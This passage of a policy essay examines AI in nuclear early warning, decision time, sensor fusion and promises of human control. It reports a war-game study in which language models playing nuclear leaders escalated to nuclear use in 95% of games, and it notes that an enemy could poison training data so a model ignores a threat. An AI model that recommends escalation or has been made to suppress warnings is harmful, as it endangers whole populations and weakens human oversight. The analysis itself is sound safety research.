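AI could analyse sensor data, advise leaders or launch weapons, and governments have been much more open about some of these uses than others.

The United States has published more about sensor analysis than any other country. American warning systems already use partly automated technology to detect and track missiles, but they rely on human operators to interpret the results (Agahi 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). In 2024 the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

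American statements about using AI for advice are vaguer. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, a July 2026 speech by Daryl Kimball, quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helped to interpret vast amounts of data. The quotation does not show whether the data include missile warnings, or whether the results would reach a president in a crisis. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports a broader ambition from Admiral Richard Correll, who leads the command. He said that the first country to harness AI responsibly for tasks from sensing to command and control would gain a "profound, possibly existential advantage". He also wanted AI to preserve human judgment.

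In TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, U.S. Air Force and Space Force officers stress that a machine alone will never decide to use nuclear weapons and that people will always be "in or at least on the loop". A person in the loop has to approve an action before it happens, while a person on the loop watches and can intervene. Being on the loop is a much weaker safeguard when there are only minutes to intervene. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that people who rely too heavily on a system can slip from being in the loop to being on it, even if the rules don't change.

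Russia and China have disclosed much less. China agreed with the United States in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a commentary in the online magazine AI Frontiers, cites a study that found no projects for nuclear decisions among more than 9,000 AI project requests the Chinese military had published. This is useful evidence about launch authority but weaker evidence about early warning, because a project to classify satellite signals might not count as a nuclear decision, and the military could keep its most sensitive requests secret.

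Russia's position is known mostly from its diplomatic statements. It told the United Nations that the nuclear powers should first discuss the subject among themselves. Podvig's documents indicate that the Soviet Union never made retaliation fully automatic.

### Where the minutes would come from

In the earlier timeline for a Russian ICBM attack, the president had about ten minutes to decide. We can use that timeline to test the claim that AI gives the president more time. The time savings below are rough guesses.

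| Step | Minutes now | Minutes software might save |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch and radars confirm it | 10 | 0 |
| Officers assess the data | 3 (assumed) | 2 |
| The president joins the call | 1 (assumed) | 0 |
| Advisers describe the attack and the options | 3 (assumed) | 1 to 2 |
| The Pentagon sends the order and crews launch | 3 | Less than 1 |

The president would then have about 13 or 14 minutes instead of ten. Faster processing would not shorten the longest step, because a radar cannot detect a missile below its horizon. The gain would be larger if people are slower than the table assumes. If officers needed ten minutes to assess the data and software cut that to one, the president would have 12 minutes to decide instead of three.

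Software would help less with a missile from a nearby submarine. During the Mount Hebo alarm, Odom had no second sensor to check the radar against, and processing the radar's track faster would not have given him one.

Calling the president on the basis of satellite data alone would gain more time than all the savings in the table combined. If a program reported 99% confidence from that data, the early call could seem safe. Whether it was safe would depend on how the program had arrived at 99%, which nobody on the call would have time to investigate.

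The time savings look larger for false alarms. On 3 June 1980, NORAD took about 15 minutes to assess the data as false, and the last conference ended after 32 minutes. A program that compared the outgoing missile counts with the sensor reports could have flagged the mismatch within seconds. That could have kept SAC's crews in their quarters, though it might not have ended the conference at once, because people would still have had to agree.

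### Longer deliberation or a faster expected response

Faster analysis helps only if leaders use the time it saves for judgment. In the earlier model of a 30-day crisis, the chance that at least one alarm remained unresolved at the deadline was about 50%. If software halved the time needed to resolve an alarm, that chance would fall to about 2%. But if planners then halved the time allowed for a decision, it would return to about 50%.

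The model is simple, and it assumes that software speeds up the analysis of hard and easy alarms equally. It still shows why the same software could make a crisis much safer or leave the risk unchanged.

Machine analysis may add to the pressure to decide quickly. The officers in TWZ's account present faster decision cycles as one of AI's benefits. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, argues that rapid machine output shortens the time for action and could leave less room for deliberation and diplomacy. The defender's software cannot make a warhead arrive sooner, so it does not change the last moment for launching before impact, but it can lead people to expect a decision earlier. For example, a president whose system delivers an assessment in one minute may face advisers who want an answer within three.

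An opponent's weapons can shorten the decision window. AI Frontiers points out that hypersonic glide vehicles are not significantly faster than ICBMs, but can manoeuvre around sensors and so get much closer before being detected. It estimates that they cut a decision window of 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten. Faster machine analysis might recover only part of the lost time.

Recent use of AI in conventional war is not encouraging. Agahi reports that AI greatly reduced the time American forces needed to choose targets in the 2026 war against Iran, and according to AI Frontiers, they struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. Much of the saved time apparently went into striking more targets. Agahi presents a strike on a school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning about relying on machine assessments without adequately checking the intelligence behind them.

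AI Frontiers replies that nuclear war is different because planners choose most targets in advance and do not need to find and strike thousands of moving objects. That is a good reason to expect less demand for AI in nuclear targeting, but a weaker reason to expect less demand in warning, the part of nuclear operations where minutes matter most.

### What a combined score would hide

A program that combines data from several sensors might report only one number, such as the probability of an attack. Two very different situations could then look identical.

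Suppose a satellite and a radar both report weak signs of an attack, and each sign triples the odds of an attack. Together the two signs multiply the odds by nine. Now suppose the satellite reports a very strong sign, which multiplies the odds by 180, but a working radar that should detect 95% of attacks shows nothing. The lack of a radar detection divides the odds by 20, so they again increase ninefold.

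When both signals are weak, the officers may have to wait for better data. But when one sensor sends a strong signal and another that should agree with it is silent, they should suspect a fault and call the satellite's ground station. The combined score would hide this disagreement, so they wouldn't know to make that call. Officers at NORAD rejected the alarms of 1979 and 1980 largely because they could see this kind of disagreement.

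Designers could show the raw reports next to the score. This would improve on the displays of 1980, when SAC and NORAD each had only part of the information. But people might still stop looking at the raw reports once the score has proved reliable, as participants in the automation-bias experiments often did.

If all the sensor data passed through one program, a fault in that program could affect the data from all the otherwise independent sensors at once. Keeping the direct lines from the sensors and running the program alongside them would avoid this.

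According to Chatham House, Petrov could distrust the reliability rating on Oko's console because he had spent several weeks debugging the main computer and knew the software well. Few officers would know a large trained model that well, and even its designers might not be able to explain a particular rating.

### Learning from attacks that never happened

Engineers train a model on many examples labeled with the right answers. Decades of missile tests and space launches have supplied plenty of examples of rockets, so a model can learn from real data to identify whether a hot spot is a rocket, roughly what type it is and where it is heading.

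There is no collection of real nuclear attacks to train a model on, so developers have to use simulations, which reflect what planners think an enemy would do. AI Frontiers lists the lack of real data among its reasons for thinking that nobody will trust machines with nuclear decisions. RSIS adds that there are few benchmarks for judging whether a model's output is accurate.

A model trained on planners' attack scenarios would probably have rated the test scenario behind the November 1979 alarm as almost certainly real. It would have been more likely to reject the warning if it had also been trained to compare the display with the raw sensor data, as the officers did.

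A model could also make the opposite error and dismiss a real attack. If it were trained on massive simulated attacks, it might dismiss a warning of five missiles, as Petrov did, even if the cause was a small or unauthorised strike rather than sunlight. Chatham House notes that programmers could have put Petrov's reasoning about numbers into the software, but could not have anticipated every situation. It also warns that a system trained in one environment may not work in another. The Norwegian rocket of 1995 is an example, because it was larger than any of the hundreds launched from Andøya before it and had no close match among them.

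Supporting a failure rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 error-free trials. A computer could run that many simulations quickly, but the result would apply only to false alarms like the simulated ones. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, describes a 2020 instruction in which US Strategic Command treats nuclear command and control as a system whose reliability it can test and quantify. This approach works well for procedures that crews can repeat, such as passing an order to a missile base, but it would reveal little about how a model would respond to an attack unlike any it had been trained on.

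An enemy could also tamper with the training data. RSIS warns that this might teach a model to ignore a particular threat, perhaps without anyone noticing until a crisis. An attacker would gain more from a missed warning than from a false one, so this danger is mainly a reason to keep other ways of detecting an attack. A false alarm might suit a third country or a group that wanted to start a war between two other countries.

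### False signals and faulty equipment

Supporters of AI can answer much of this by pointing out that a model needs to recognise clouds, satellites, debris and broken circuits rather than nuclear war, and that there are many real examples of all of these.

Agahi describes three ways software could help. Northrop Grumman's program uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. Another program could compare the infrared signal from a suspected launch with those from known launches. A third could look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that suggest a malfunction. Checks like these might have helped in each of the four famous cases, although some would not have required AI.

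| Alarm | Check that could have helped | What the check would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Compare every missile on the display with the sensor reports | An ordinary program, separate from the computer that produced the display |
| June 1980 | Flag counts that differ between posts or change impossibly fast | An ordinary program |
| September 1983 | Compare the infrared signal, moment by moment, with those of earlier launches | Examples of real launches and of sunlight at many angles |
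| January 1995 | Compare the radar track with announced launches | Norway's notice, with a planned trajectory |

AI would probably have helped most in 1983. A rising rocket moves and changes brightness in a characteristic way, and a model trained on enough examples might have learned to tell it from a reflection. However, Oko had been in formal service for only nine months, so its engineers may have had few examples of the unusual lighting that caused the error. In 1995, software would not have helped if it never received the launch notice.

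Agahi is also right that detecting a launch is easier than deciding whether it is a threat, because that judgment can depend on politics and military events that the sensors do not record. The safest use of AI is therefore to point out reasons to doubt a warning and leave the decision to people. Even then, a program that wrongly labels a real missile as debris could delay the response to an attack. For a country that can survive an attack and still retaliate, a delay is much less harmful than a mistaken launch.

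### War games and advice

In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a study in which three large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Their moves ranged from concessions to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one model used a nuclear weapon, usually a tactical one meant for use on or near a battlefield. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare.

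AI Frontiers writes that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". The figure is the share of games with at least one nuclear use, so it doesn't mean that the models chose nuclear weapons on almost every turn.

AI Frontiers' main criticism is that the study examines a situation that governments will avoid. It argues that no leader would hand the most important decision of their life to a machine, or follow its advice against their own judgment. It adds that an AI system would first have to resist manipulation by opponents, which has proved very difficult. This is persuasive about everyday politics, but *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A government that agreed would have a motive to automate a launch, and AI Frontiers does not consider that motive.

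The criticism is less convincing when a model only gives advice. A model could influence a president's decision without overruling him, by drafting the list of options or summarising the enemy's intentions, and he might not know which parts of a briefing came from a machine. Payne's results are a reason to test such systems for a tendency to recommend escalation, but they do not show how often a real leader would accept the recommendation. A model playing a game may also behave differently from one advising a government.

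The study has little bearing on warning itself, because it tested how models choose to act in a crisis, not whether they can tell from satellite or radar data that an attack is real. A model that escalates too readily would make a false alarm more dangerous only if people had already failed to reject the alarm.

### Promises of human control

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Most of these promises cover the decision to use the weapons, but include little about the information people would base that decision on.

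| Commitment | What it covers | Whether it covers warning data |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| Britain and France | Human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions | Probably, because warnings inform decisions |
| Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 | A human in the loop for nuclear decisions, as AI Frontiers describes it | Not explicitly |
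| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | Human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications | Possibly, depending on the definition |

The British and French commitment is the most useful of these for false alarms because it includes the word "informing." The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy used nearly the same language about decisions by the president. But none of these statements explains what human control of a warning would involve. The wording might allow an officer to approve a machine's assessment without being able to examine the data.

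The UN General Assembly came closer to addressing the problem in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution it adopted on 1 December. In the preamble, it expressed concern about misleading machine outputs and shorter response times. It demanded human control and oversight of command, control and communications systems, and urged nuclear states to declare that these systems would not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. It did not mention early warning. RSIS's definition of nuclear command, control and communications includes systems for "situational awareness", which would cover warning sensors, but a government could choose a narrower definition.

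The resolution is not legally binding. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. RSIS reports that China, India and Pakistan abstained.

States could vote against the resolution and still support human control. Britain and France opposed it despite their own commitment to such control, and joined the United States in objecting that the text left out AI's potential benefits. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) also quotes an American warning about a "global governance regime", but this concerned a broader resolution on military AI that the Assembly's disarmament committee approved the same day.

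In late 2026 the commitments were still mostly general. The Assembly had put the subject on the agenda for its 2026 session. According to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026), the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for keeping the weapons under human control at a conference in early December, which the nuclear powers did not attend. A month earlier, Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) had argued that governments needed to turn the principle into operational safeguards.

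The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September, explains why the principle of human control is not enough. If leaders depend on machine assessments, or have too little time to decide without them, it is unclear how much control they have. The paper recommends that every nuclear state hold regular, independent reviews of how its systems could fail, including those that use AI.

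Such a review could define human control through rules that inspectors can check. Officers would always have each sensor's raw reports and know when each sensor should be able to detect the supposed attack. An assessment that used the same data as the original warning could not count as independent confirmation. Planners would have to state how any time saved by software would be used, so that it did not simply lead to a shorter deadline. A country could adopt these rules without telling its rivals how its warning system works.
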